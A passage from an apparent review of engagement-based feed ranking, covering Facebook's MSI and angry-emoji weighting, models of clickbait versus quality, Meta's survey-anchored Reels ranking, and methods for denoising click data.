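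By Facebook's own measures, the change mostly worked. It slowed the decline in comments and generally raised the number of daily users. Readers also found posts from close connections more trustworthy and meaningful. Hagey and Horwitz write that time spent fell, but a 2019 note that Metz read lists time in the feed among the gains. The effect varied by country, and Facebook soon mixed in more video in eleven countries. In surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

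### Complaints from publishers and political parties

Later in 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that its ranking was rewarding divisive material. A BuzzFeed list of things white people are guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on animals and self-care had trouble reaching an audience. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

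BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year, so it had a reason to complain. But when a Facebook researcher looked into the complaint in November, he or she found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks. The same was true for 13 other popular publishers and sites.

Political parties made a similar complaint. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried not to attack their opponents but used what worked.

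A report in Stars and Stripes (2021), originally from *The Washington Post*, includes an outside check by Dominik Batorski of the analytics firm Sotrender. He found that negative posts by the major Polish parties were more likely to be widely shared after 2018, while both positive and negative posts had done well before. Yet one of the two largest parties, Civic Platform, had already turned negative in 2015, after losing elections, and the other, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski's data give stronger support to the claim that the rewards changed than to the claim that parties changed with them. The data cover only official pages, though, and much of the parties' online campaigning took place elsewhere.

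Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that in some countries these had been growing for decades. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) accused the newspaper of quoting selectively from leaked material and argued that a company can decline a researcher's proposal because of its other drawbacks without ignoring the research. These replies concern Facebook's motives and its share of the blame for polarisation. The parties had made the narrower claim that attacks now brought more attention. On this point, Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice-president, conceded that people will exploit any optimisation in some way.

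The documents also record one of the trade-offs Clegg had in mind. Facebook had removed a boost for posts likely to be reshared in long chains, but only for civic and health topics, where early tests showed this reduced false content. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led the work, proposed going further to improve what people saw. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI, which Facebook had introduced as a proxy for people's well-being.

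### The angry reaction loses its weight

In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) used the same documents to trace how much weight Facebook's ranking gave the angry emoji. From 2017 it counted as much as five likes, on the theory that choosing an emoji takes more effort and signals a stronger response. Zuckerberg had suggested that people use it to show dislike, although the ranking would then show them more of what they disliked. By 2019 Facebook's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and low-quality political news. Facebook cut the weight to four in 2018, later to one and a half, and to zero in September 2020.

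Reason (2021) objected that the coverage overstated the role of anger, because the "love" emoji had the same weight and people used it about 25 times as often. The weekly totals in a 2020 document support this, with 63 billion likes, 11 billion loves and 429 million angry reactions. At five points each, the loves would be worth 55 billion points and the angry reactions about 2 billion. Angry reactions can't have driven the average feed, though they could have mattered a good deal on the posts where they were concentrated. A long, hostile comment was also worth six angry emojis, and cutting the emoji's weight did not reduce the comment's.

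After Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before. The cut may not fully explain these results, because it was part of a wider revision in which Facebook also stopped counting one-character comments. People had used these comments to push posts up the feed because each was worth 15 likes.

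Facebook also put no upper limit on a post's score. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion. Facebook demoted some harmful posts by halving their scores, which made no practical difference to posts with scores that high.

### A model of quality and clickbait

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model what creators do when they compete on engagement. Each creator makes one post and chooses how much quality q to put into it and how much gaming g, meaning clickbait, offensiveness or any other trick that raises engagement at the reader's expense. In their simplest example,

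engagement = q + g

benefit to the user = q − g/t + α

cost to the creator = q + γg

Here t is the user's tolerance for gaming, α is the value to the user of a post made with no effort, compared with doing something else, and γ is the cost of gaming relative to quality, with 0 ≤ γ < 1. The platform shows the post with the highest engagement among those the user would accept, which are those with a benefit of at least zero. The creator of that post receives 1, and every creator bears their own costs. In equilibrium, no creator can do better by changing only their own choice.

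Gaming increases engagement as much as quality does but takes less effort, so a creator starts with gaming. At g = tα the user's benefit reaches zero, and any more gaming would drive the user away unless the creator also adds quality of at least q = g/t − α. Posts with more gaming therefore need more quality, and the winning posts are high in both.

With two creators, t = 1, α = 1 and free gaming (γ = 0), each creator sets g = 1 + q, the most gaming that the user will accept. Engagement is then 1 + 2q, so the post with the higher quality wins. If both creators chose the same quality, either could win outright by adding a little more, so in equilibrium each picks q uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A post of quality q wins with probability q and costs q to produce, so creators break even on average. The winning post averages 2/3 in quality and 5/3 in gaming, which gives the user an average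 benefit of 2/3 − 5/3 + 1 = 0.

If the platform recommended posts at random, effort wouldn't improve a creator's chances of being recommended, so creators would put in none and the user would get α, which is 1. The table also includes a case where gaming takes half as much effort as quality and a case where the platform can observe quality and rank by it directly.

| Ranking by | Average quality seen | Average gaming seen | Benefit to the user |
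|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, free gaming | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Engagement, gaming at half the cost of quality | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

(The last two rows assume that creators don't bother with gaming when it brings them nothing, as they wouldn't if it had even a tiny cost.)

The second row illustrates a theorem in the paper that, when users are alike, making gaming harder lowers the average quality they see, because creators spend more of their effort on gaming. Immorlica and colleagues infer that platforms might raise quality by publishing their metrics, as Twitter did, so that creators no longer spend effort working out how to game them. In this example, easier gaming raises quality from 0.14 to 0.67, but the user gains nothing because the harm from the extra bait outweighs the improvement.

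Immorlica and colleagues prove that when all users have the same tolerance, ranking by engagement leaves them worse off than random recommendation if α is above zero, meaning that effortless posts are worth seeing. A friend's snapshot probably is, and competition for engagement eliminates the value users would have got from it. If α is zero or less, as with spam, users get no value under either method. Random recommendation is a low standard for comparison, since it gives creators no reason to make anything good.

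In a version of Kleinberg and colleagues' model with two types of user who differ in tolerance, engagement ranking can do better than random choice when their tolerances are close and worse when they are far apart. A tolerant user still gets some of the benefit from a post made for a less tolerant one. With many distinct types, creators may each aim at an audience too small to justify much effort. Engagement, the platform's own measure, can then be lower than it would be under a ranking by quality.

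### Testing the model

To check whether gaming and quality rise together, Immorlica and colleagues used survey answers from 1,730 people about tweets, which Milli and colleagues had collected for their Twitter audit. They used readers' ratings of the tweet author's anger as a proxy for gaming, and the number of likes as a proxy for quality. In the ranked feed, the rank correlation between the two was 0.13, and it was positive for both political and non-political tweets. In the chronological feed it was also positive, except for non-political tweets, where it was indistinguishable from zero.

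This is weak support. A correlation of 0.13 means that anger accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the ranking of tweets by likes. Likes are also a form of engagement, so if angry tweets attract likes from people who feel the same way, the correlation would appear even if nobody had put more work into them.

Peretti's complaint doesn't fit the prediction well either. He described divisive posts crowding out other material, whereas in the model the successful posts combine bait with more quality. One reason may be that the model assumes users know what a post is worth before they open it, which Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Viewers who clicked on the boxing thumbnail found out only afterwards. In such cases, a creator can add bait without raising quality to compensate, at least until the audience learns to distrust the source.

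The model also assumes that creators know what the ranking rewards. Facebook kept its weights secret, and some YouTube creators guessed wrong. Shim and Jhaver (2025), in *The Pin of Shame*, studied creators who pin hostile comments to the top of their own pages, partly because they believe the algorithm favours controversy. Some tolerate distressing replies to gain reach. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) cites earlier research on creators who turn to clickbait or conspiracy posts for the same reason. Such beliefs can shape what people publish whether or not they are true, and a platform that corrects its weights without announcing it may not change those beliefs.

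Some newer evidence suggests that gaming increases engagement. *Auditing Engagement Incentives in the Kidfluencer Ecosystem* (2026) finds more engagement on videos of child influencers that contain scripted conflict or emotional bait than on ordinary family footage. Product promotion had no such advantage. The finding is an association, and it may arise because more skilled producers use more scripts. *CHASE* (2026) studies adaptation directly, but in a simulation. One language model rewrote documents over 20 rounds to improve their ranking by another model. Although the ranking model stayed fixed, the relationship between high rank and quality changed along with the documents.

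Real creators respond quickly to money. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026) examines what happened after the Chinese social network Weibo began paying users who write corrective notes on posts. Over the next 90 days, the number of contributors and notes rose sharply above the level projected from earlier trends. The quality of the notes stayed close to its trend, while engagement per note fell well below its own, with no sign that contributors had made each note more provocative. In the theoretical model of *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a platform that pays creators directly relies less on exposure to reward them, so it recommends fewer posts that viewers don't want.

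A publisher's response also depends on whether it earns money from subscriptions. The creators in Immorlica and colleagues' model want only to be shown, which roughly describes a site funded by advertising. *Engagement vs. Commitment* (2026) estimates that polarising news articles keep readers on a publisher's site for longer but make them less likely to subscribe. In the raw data, readers of polarising articles subscribe more, and the negative effect appears only after adjusting for the fact that readers choose their own articles. The estimate comes from a politically heated period and from readers whose choice of articles outside circumstances could change, so the average effect may be much smaller. But even a smaller loss of subscribers could cost a newspaper more than it earns from the few extra advertisements those readers see. Unlike an advertising-funded site, a newspaper that depends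 on subscriptions therefore has a reason to limit polarising articles.

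## Survey answers as a check on watch time at Facebook Reels

YouTube's "valued watchtime" used a small number of star ratings to decide which minutes of viewing should count. Any platform that tries this has to use a signal that few people give to judge the value of plentiful ones, such as clicks and seconds watched. Researchers at Twitter chose a rarely used button as the scarce signal and assumed they knew what it meant. Meta instead asks randomly chosen viewers a survey question.

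### An anchor for the other signals

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treat value as a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user values an item and 0 otherwise. Engineers can see only the behaviour it influences. If they could calculate P(V = 1 | behaviour), the chance that someone values an item given everything they did with it, they could rank by that instead of choosing weights by hand. They can't calculate it from logs alone, because the same clicks could come from delight or annoyance. The method therefore needs an anchor variable, a behaviour whose meaning the researchers assume. They chose Twitter's "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a tweet they value.

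A simplified example shows how the anchor helps interpret other signals. Suppose users value half of all tweets and press the button on 1% of all tweets, and whether they press it depends only on whether they value the tweet. If they never press it on tweets they value, they must press it on 2% of the tweets they don't. If they press it on only 0.2% of the tweets they retweet, they must not value a tenth of those tweets, since 0.2/2 = 0.1. There is therefore a 90% chance that a user values a tweet they retweet.

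Now suppose people usually click on a tweet to find out what it is before pressing the button, so that the press rate among clicked tweets is 3%. The same calculation then gives 150% of clicked tweets as unvalued, and a −50% chance that the user valued a clicked tweet. When Milli and colleagues fitted a model this simple to three days of Twitter notifications, nearly all of its estimates were negative.

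The final model lets clicking and opening affect the chance that someone presses the button, and it relies on three weaker assumptions. First, whether the person valued the tweet must affect that chance, whatever else they did. Second, pressing the button must not cause any of the other behaviours in the model. Third, once someone has pressed it, their earlier clicks must give no further information about whether they valued the tweet. The third assumption is plausible if people press only when they are sure. It fails if people who press without reading the tweet dislike it, while some who press after reading it enjoyed it but have had enough of the topic.

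A click lowered the estimated chance of value from 50% to 32% when the model left out the links from clicking and opening to the button, but raised it to 65% when the model included them. A reply raised it to 93%, and a retweet raised it even more. A long stay in the app was good evidence of value when the notification had brought the user there (91%) and much weaker evidence when the user was already in the app (64%). A formula with one fixed weight per behaviour can't make that distinction.

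The estimate for clicks depends less on the anchor than it seems to. To separate clicking from value, Milli and colleagues compared notifications sent at random with notifications chosen by Twitter's algorithm. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones, and this assumption determines the 65% figure. If the algorithm had already learnt to attract clicks, as they acknowledge it might have, the comparison would overstate how well clicks indicate value.

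The 93% for replies may also be a poor guide to feeds, because Epstein and colleagues later found people on X replying to posts that clashed with their values. An angry reader who wants to keep arguing has no reason to press "See less often", so the anchor would miss the anger. Alternatively, the notifications may have provoked fewer quarrels than the feed did. Twitter's "favorite" is a flawed positive anchor because people also used it to bookmark tweets or to end conversations. Milli and colleagues checked that their estimates were in a sensible order and suggested comparing them with survey answers, but had not yet done so.

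### From a question to a ranking score

Reels is Facebook's feed of short videos. Meta's *New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels* (2023) introduced "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons, which temporarily raise or lower the score of a video and others like it. Only people who feel strongly enough to press a button give this feedback. In January 2026 Meta described a different approach, the User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model. Meta picks viewing sessions at random and asks viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" It collects thousands of answers a day, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

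Many people ignore the question, and those who answer may differ from those who don't, so Meta weights the answers. Suppose heavy and light users each receive half of the surveys. Heavy users answer 4% of theirs, and 60% of their answers are high. Light users answer 1%, and 30% of their answers are high. Without weighting, the estimated share of good matches is 54%. Counting each light user's answer four times lowers it to 45%, which is correct if those who answered resemble the rest of their group. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes how another team at Meta weighted a similar survey by estimating each person's chance of answering from their age, region, activity and time on the platform. Weighting can't correct for a difference the platform hasn't recorded. For example, if light users answer mainly when a video delights them, 30% is too high an estimate for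 that group.

Meta then reduces the five possible answers to two classes, which simplifies training and removes some noise. Bakhshi and colleagues counted 4 and 5 as positive and 1 and 2 as negative. They left out the 3s because including them made their model worse at separating the two classes.

A few thousand answers a day can't train a large ranking model. Meta already has one that predicts likes, shares and other actions, so it trains a small model on top, which takes those predictions as inputs along with some features of the user and the video. Its output is the probability that the viewer is satisfied with the match. In the version by Bakhshi and colleagues, the small model is a logistic regression:

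P(positive answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)))

Each x is an input, such as the predicted chance of a like, and training on the survey answers sets the weights w and the constant b. If people often watch a kind of video to the end and then rate it poorly, the weight on predicted viewing time shrinks or turns negative. The survey serves as the anchor, so engineers no longer need to assume what a button means, though they do need to assume that survey answers mean what they appear to mean.

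Meta uses the score at two stages of ranking. Early on, the score helps revise Meta's profile of each user's interests and find candidate videos that fit. At the end, it is added as a term in the final formula, where a high score gives a video a modest boost and a low one demotes it. In the model Bakhshi and colleagues describe, a video gets a fixed bonus if its predicted probability is above 0.76, a penalty that grows as the probability falls below 0.38, and no adjustment in between. Because the bonus is fixed, a video at 0.99 gets no more than one at 0.8, which limits the damage if the highest scores are also the least reliable. The team set the upper threshold so that about 80% of boosted videos would have received a positive survey answer. It accepted more errors in demotions, where about 40% of the videos would have received a positive answer.

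Other systems use a similar design. *USM* (2024) describes a survey model for reducing bad experiences, which recommenders tend to neglect because negative feedback is scarce. In Meta's *Friend Bubbles* (2026), Facebook asks randomly selected users whether they feel close to a particular connection in real life, and a model trained on the answers estimates closeness for other pairs.

### Accuracy and live results

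Meta compared the UTIS model with the rule of thumb it had previously used to identify interests. Precision is the share of flagged matches that viewers confirmed, recall is the share of real matches that the model found, and accuracy is the share of all predictions that were correct. The counts in the last two rows are derived from the percentages.

| | Old rule | UTIS model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
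| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Matches found per 1,000 videos | 178 | 260 |
| False matches per 1,000 videos | 191 | 151 |

Both columns imply that about 39% of the videos in the test were real matches. A rule that always answered "no match" would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's old rule. The UTIS model's accuracy is about 11 points above that 61%, a moderate improvement. The model was also trained on the same kind of answer used to test it, which gave it an advantage.

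Social Media Today reported that Meta's alignment with users' true interests had risen from 48.3% to more than 70%, but the first figure is the old precision and the second is the new accuracy. Comparing them suggests a gain of 23 points, while precision rose by 15 points and accuracy by 12.

In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. If the 5.4% is a relative change and 39% of ratings were high to begin with, about two more videos in every hundred earned a high rating. Meta also reports better retention, more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones. Its post doesn't include margins of error or the length of the test.

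A rise in engagement alone could mean that the new feed was harder to put down. But ratings also improved, and they came from viewers' own answers rather than the model's predictions of them. This makes it less likely that the rise in engagement was harmful, though people can find a video closely matched to their interests and still regret the time they spent watching.

Engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, found a smaller effect. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the platform attaches a survey to about 0.5% of views and viewers respond to fewer than 2% of the surveys, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. To keep behavioural data from outweighing these few answers, the engineers gave the survey its own parameters, which only survey answers can change. The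 main model uses the resulting information, and an extra term in training moves its rankings towards the preferences viewers stated.

"Satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5% in two parts of the platform over seven days, and watch time rose by about half a per cent in each. Meta's gain in high ratings was six to ten times as large, but the two companies asked different questions and started from different systems. The timing of the question may also matter. Kuaishou asks whether viewers are satisfied only after they have watched seven seconds or half of the video, so its survey misses videos they skip at once. Bakhshi and colleagues surveyed people about skipped videos as well.

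### Interest, return and benefit

Meta asks about interest in its survey because it believes a feed closer to people's interests will bring them back. Bakhshi and colleagues tested part of that belief between December 2024 and January 2025 by asking three questions, each to a separate sample of users in 18 countries. One was the interest question, which received 58,872 answers. The others were whether the video had been worth the viewer's time and how likely the viewer was to return to the platform for more posts like it.

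The researchers then tried to predict whether each person would come back the next day. A model without any survey answer was right 78.0% of the time. Adding the answer on interest raised accuracy to 78.2%, which was not a significant improvement, and adding the answer on time well spent did not improve it. Adding the answer on returning raised accuracy to 83.0%.

This doesn't contradict Meta's claim that the UTIS model improved retention. One person's opinion of one video may do little to predict whether they will return tomorrow, but choosing hundreds of videos better could still make them more likely to return. The claim therefore depends on the A/B test, for which Meta gives no retention figure. When Bakhshi and colleagues used the question about returning in a live ranking for 14 days, sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, with a margin of error nearly as large. Reports of bad content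 fell by about 1.4% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%.

The question that best predicts whether viewers return is also the one closest to the company's own goal. A viewer may correctly expect to come back to videos they would rather give up, and would then have to answer "very likely". Asking whether a video was worth the time measures the viewer's benefit more closely, but a platform judged on retention has less reason to use that question. The choice of question matters more for some subjects than for others. For videos about learning and DIY, answers about returning correlated at 0.69 with answers about time well spent and at 0.55 with answers about interest. For videos about celebrities, technology and fashion, the correlations were 0.51 with time well spent and 0.65 with interest.

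Users' own survey answers improved predictions of who would return, especially among users with short histories. AUC, which measures how well a model ranks users who return above those who don't (0.5 is chance), rose from 0.63 to 0.70 for these users and from 0.83 to 0.86 overall. In everyday use, though, nearly every answer is predicted from other predictions, which are poor for users with little history. Meta lists sparse histories as an area for improvement, along with bias in who receives and answers the survey. Its post doesn't report a test on held-out users, which would show how much worse the model does for newcomers.

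All of these results come from the companies that run the feeds. In *Better Feeds*, Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) consider answers to in-feed surveys a stronger and less ambiguous signal than likes or passive scrolling. They also want platforms to exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months, publish the aggregate results and have them independently audited. In Facebook's experiment with removing quality terms, activity rose at first but the gain later reversed, which shows why a two-week test isn't enough.

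### When large gains cost little engagement

It may seem surprising that a ranking can serve people better without losing engagement. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, work out a case in which this is possible even though the platform never measures how much people benefit. In each round, the platform offers a user two items. The user takes whichever is better, or neither. There are two types of item. Everyone gives popular items a base value of 1, while a small fraction p of users gives niche items a value of (1 − p)/p and everyone else gives them −1. With p = 1%, one user in a hundred values niche items at 99. Some random variation affects the value of each item and of doing something else, which averages 0. For two items with base values a and b, the standard formulas are

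chance that the user takes one = (eᵃ + eᵇ) / (1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

average benefit = ln(1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

For an ordinary user, two popular items give an engagement rate of 84.5% and a benefit of 1.86. Replacing one with a niche item lowers these figures to 75.5% and 1.41. So when niche enthusiasts are rare enough, the ranking with the most engagement never shows niche items, and the platform never finds out who the enthusiasts are.

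The researchers' alternative is a simple heuristic called PEAR. It starts by showing each user one popular and one niche item and updates its estimate of the chance that the user is an enthusiast. If the estimate drops below the initial p, it switches to popular items only. When enthusiasts are very rare and very keen, a single refusal of the niche item is enough to trigger the switch. An ordinary user turns down the niche item 91% of the time, so the trial lasts about 1.1 rounds on average.

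PEAR's results depend on how much weight the platform gives to future rounds. If only the current round counts, PEAR lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises average benefit by 29.3%. With a discount factor of 0.99, which gives a choice 100 rounds away 37% of the weight of one made now, it lowers engagement by only 0.12% and raises average benefit by 53.4%.

Nearly all of the 53% gain goes to the few enthusiasts, because in the model their enjoyment is greater the rarer they are. Everyone else loses a little during the trial. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with a less extreme spread of tastes and a platform given none of the values in advance. Trying both types for a while and then settling on the one the user chose more often gave similar results, as long as strong niche tastes were rare enough.

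The model also assumes that people always choose what is best for them, so it has no moreish content in Kleinberg and colleagues' sense. Its problem comes from counting a choice worth 99 the same as a choice worth 1. A survey can help with that only if its scale can record the difference, and Meta reduces the answers to two classes before training its model. UTIS may find more people with niche tastes, as the increase in niche videos suggests, but it can't identify which of them care most.

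### Asking about a video or about a feed

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they want, from revealed preferences, which are what they choose. Platforms have known for years that the two can conflict. In a 2018 note quoted by Moehring and colleagues, Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

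Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied this conflict among Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources in a mock feed. To learn how people explain this gap, the researchers interviewed only those who showed it, with a final sample of 20. Of the 38 people who passed the other checks, 34 had a gap, but a small sample of paid online volunteers is a weak basis for estimating how common it is.

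In the interviews, participants built a news feed for an imaginary person. They considered the result more satisfying than a feed designed for engagement, and its sources were more reliable. Accuracy and diversity mattered most to them, though they also kept some posts because the person would find them entertaining or relevant. Choosing for somebody else was meant to make participants less tempted to give answers that sounded respectable, but it may also have made restraint easier than choosing for themselves. The study doesn't show whether participants would have kept reading the feeds they made.

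The exercise did bring out preferences that a question about one video can't capture, such as a wish for a more diverse feed. A viewer might honestly rate each of ten cookery videos a five and still wish they had seen something else, but a model trained on those ratings would recommend more cookery videos. Kim and colleagues argue for asking people about their broader values as well, since no platform can ask about every item and answers about a few are hard to generalise. Broad answers are also hard to use, because someone has to turn "more diverse" into a number before a ranking can use it. Stated preferences may also conflict with one another. In the 2023 Twitter audit, the feed built from users' own ratings contained fewer posts from the other political side, which is unlikely to be what Kim and colleagues' participants meant by diversity.

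## Separating noise from taste in click data

Meta uses survey answers to interpret clicks and viewing time, but many recommenders have little or no survey data. Some researchers have therefore tried to identify misleading clicks from the click data alone.

Lu, Zhang and Ma (2018), in *Between Clicks and Satisfaction*, studied people reading news on phones in a laboratory. They compared readers' preferences for an article before reading it, after reading it and at the end of the task, and found that these preferences often changed, depending on the article's quality and the context. According to Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, participants clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time. People may read differently in a laboratory, so this figure is only a rough guide to ordinary reading. Reading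 time and reading speed helped Lu and colleagues predict whether someone had liked an article they opened, and these predictions matched people's satisfaction with a whole list of articles better than clicks did.

### Discarding clicks with high loss

A recommender estimates the chance ŷ that a given user will click on a given item. Training reduces a loss, which measures how far the estimates are from what users did. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a clicked item adds −log ŷ and an unclicked item adds −log(1 − ŷ). A click adds 0.11 if the model gave it a 90% chance and 2.30 if the model gave it a 10% chance.

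Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation*, found that mistaken clicks have a higher loss than other clicks early in training. In Adressa, a dataset from the Norwegian newspaper Adressavisen, they counted a click as mistaken if the person spent less than ten seconds on the article. In data on Amazon book purchases, they counted a purchase as mistaken if the buyer rated the book below three stars out of five. On Adressa, the difference in loss was clear during the first thousand training steps but had almost gone by the end, because a large neural network can memorise every click. Their explanation for the higher early loss is that the articles people regret opening resemble the ones they ignore, so a model that has learnt only the broad patterns gives both low scores.

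They propose two loss functions that use this early difference. The truncated loss ignores the clicks that fit worst:

truncated loss = 0 if the user clicked and −log ŷ > τ

truncated loss = the ordinary loss otherwise

The threshold τ changes during training so that the share of data discarded is

ε = min(αT, ε_max)

where T is the number of training steps so far and α sets how fast the share grows. Nothing is lost at the start, when the model can't yet separate good clicks from bad, and the share then rises to a ceiling of 5%, 10% or 20%.

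The reweighted loss keeps every click but gives less weight to those with a low estimate:

reweighted loss = ŷᵝ × (−log ŷ) for a clicked item

reweighted loss = (1 − ŷ)ᵝ × (−log(1 − ŷ)) for an unclicked item

A β of zero gives the ordinary loss, and values between 0.15 and 0.3 worked best. At β = 0.25, a click with an estimate of 90% keeps 97% of its weight, while one with an estimate of 1% keeps 32%.

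*Learning Robust Recommender from Noisy Implicit Feedback* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of the paper, trained three recommenders on all the data and tested them only on items that users had liked. Averaged over three datasets, the truncated loss improved the results by 5% to 16% and the reweighted loss by 2% to 9%, but the gains differed greatly between datasets. The table gives the change in recall for NeuMF, the recommender that gained most. Recall is the share of the liked items that appear among the model's top recommendations, which are the top 20 for Adressa and the top 50 for the other datasets.

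| Dataset | Share of interactions counted as mistaken | Recall, truncated loss | Recall, reweighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adressa (news) | 59% | −2% | +1% |
| Yelp (restaurants and bars) | 16% | +10% | +5% |
| Amazon (books) | 7% | +42% | +23% |

The method helped least on Adressa, the dataset with the most mistaken clicks. The 2020 paper assumes that mistaken clicks are a minority, which isn't true of Adressa under the ten-second rule, and discarding at most 20% of clicks would leave many mistaken ones in the data anyway. The rule may also wrongly count clicks as mistakes when readers found what they wanted in the first paragraph.

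Removing mistaken purchases probably doesn't account for all of the truncated loss's gain on Amazon. When Wang and colleagues removed every purchase with a low rating before training, NeuMF's recall in the top 20 rose by about 11%. The truncated loss, which discards purchases that fit badly on the guess that they were mistakes, raised recall in the top 50 by 42%. The comparison is rough because the lists differ in length. Discarding purchases that fit badly may also keep the model from memorising unusual ones that don't help predict the next.

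### Rare tastes also have a high loss

A recommender learns common patterns first, so early in training it gives low scores to things that only a few people love, as well as to mistaken clicks. Suppose that, in a set of 1,000 clicks, it estimates a 60% chance of a click for the 900 on popular items, 15% for the 50 made by mistake, and 10% for the 50 made by people with rare tastes. Discarding the 5% of clicks with the lowest estimates would remove all the rare-taste clicks and keep all the mistakes.

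The Amazon results make this a serious worry. With a simpler recommender called GMF, the truncated loss discarded nearly half of the mistaken purchases, but only about 10% of the purchases it discarded were mistaken. Since 7% of all purchases were mistaken, it must have discarded over a third of the purchases that people were happy with. Wang and colleagues consider discarding these purchases worthwhile because the recommendations improved overall, but some people could still be worse off.

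They checked whether inactive users suffer, since these users have few clicks to lose. When they divided users by number of interactions, GMF's results improved in all four groups. But the number of interactions doesn't measure how unusual a user's tastes are. Someone who buys two bestsellers a year may have common tastes, while a collector of books about church bells may buy one every week. A better test would group users by the popularity of the items they like. Until someone runs it, the reweighted loss is the safer choice for a service with many unusual users, though its gains are smaller.

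A few ratings can help separate noise from taste. Wang and colleagues first trained GMF on some purchases that buyers had rated well, then applied the truncated loss to the rest. Recall in the top 50 on Amazon was 0.0737, compared with 0.0707 for the truncated loss alone and 0.0609 for ordinary training. The ratings made almost no difference without the truncated loss (0.0611). For users with few ratings, they also mixed in the predictions for other people with similar known likes. This raised recall from 0.0720 to 0.0763 among those with the fewest ratings, but users with rare tastes have fewer similar people whose predictions can be used.

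### Two feedback styles

Neither loss function separates a person's taste from their feedback style, meaning how readily they click or react. Maghakian and colleagues cite a study in which older users clicked on recommendations more than three times as often as younger ones. A platform that adds up everyone's reactions will mostly reflect the tastes of the people who react most.

Suppose 100 users of type A react to 50% of the items they value and 40% of those they don't, while 200 users of type B react to 5% of the items they value and 0.5% of those they don't. All the type A users value one item, all the type B users value another, and no user values the other group's item.

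| | Item that only A values | Item that only B values |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions from A | 50 | 40 |
| Reactions from B | 1 | 10 |
| Total reactions | 51 | 50 |
| Reactions from A above its usual 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Reactions from B above its usual 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Estimated number of people who value it | 100 | 200 |

The item that serves half as many people has the higher total. After the platform subtracts the reactions each type gives to items it doesn't value, the first item still leads by 10 to 9, so it also has to divide by how much more often each type reacts when it values something. That difference is 10 percentage points for A and 4.5 for B. The ten extra reactions from A then represent 10/0.1 = 100 people, and the nine from B represent 9/0.045 = 200.

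The table uses average counts, but real counts vary by chance. If people react independently, the total ranks the better item first about 45% of the time, and the adjusted estimate does so about 84% of the time. With ten times as many users of each type, these rates become 34% and over 99.9%. More data makes the total wrong more often because its error is systematic.

The adjustment needs each type's reaction rates, which the platform can learn only if it knows what people valued. It could survey them, or give each person a short calibration, as researchers working with brain signals often do.

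### Learning the reward from ambiguous feedback

Maghakian and colleagues propose a method, IGL-P, that learns what feedback from each kind of user means with very little such calibration. The system receives information x about a user, shows an item a, and records feedback y, such as a click, a dislike or nothing. It is never given the reward r, which is 1 if the user was satisfied, 0 if indifferent and −1 if dissatisfied.

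The method trains a second model to work backwards and guess which item the user saw from the feedback. If someone likes everything, their like is no help in guessing the item. If they like only cookery videos, a like makes a cookery video much more probable. For the guess to reveal anything about satisfaction, the researchers assume that:

- a given user expresses satisfaction, indifference and dissatisfaction in the same way for all content, although different users may do so differently;
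- if the system chose items at random, users would be indifferent more than half the time;
- each kind of feedback from a given user always has the same meaning, so a click can't sometimes mean satisfaction and sometimes indifference;
- at least one signal, such as a dislike button, never comes from a satisfied user and sometimes comes from a dissatisfied one.

Under these assumptions, feedback that means indifference can't make any item much more probable than it was before:

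P(a | y, x) = P(r = 0 | a, x) × P(a | x) / P(r = 0 | x) ≤ 2P(a | x)

The limit is 2 because P(r = 0 | a, x) is at most 1 and P(r = 0 | x) is more than 1/2. If the feedback more than doubles an item's probability, the user must have been satisfied or dissatisfied. The inferred reward is then −1/α if the user gave the negative signal and 1 otherwise, where α is the share of dissatisfied users who give that signal.

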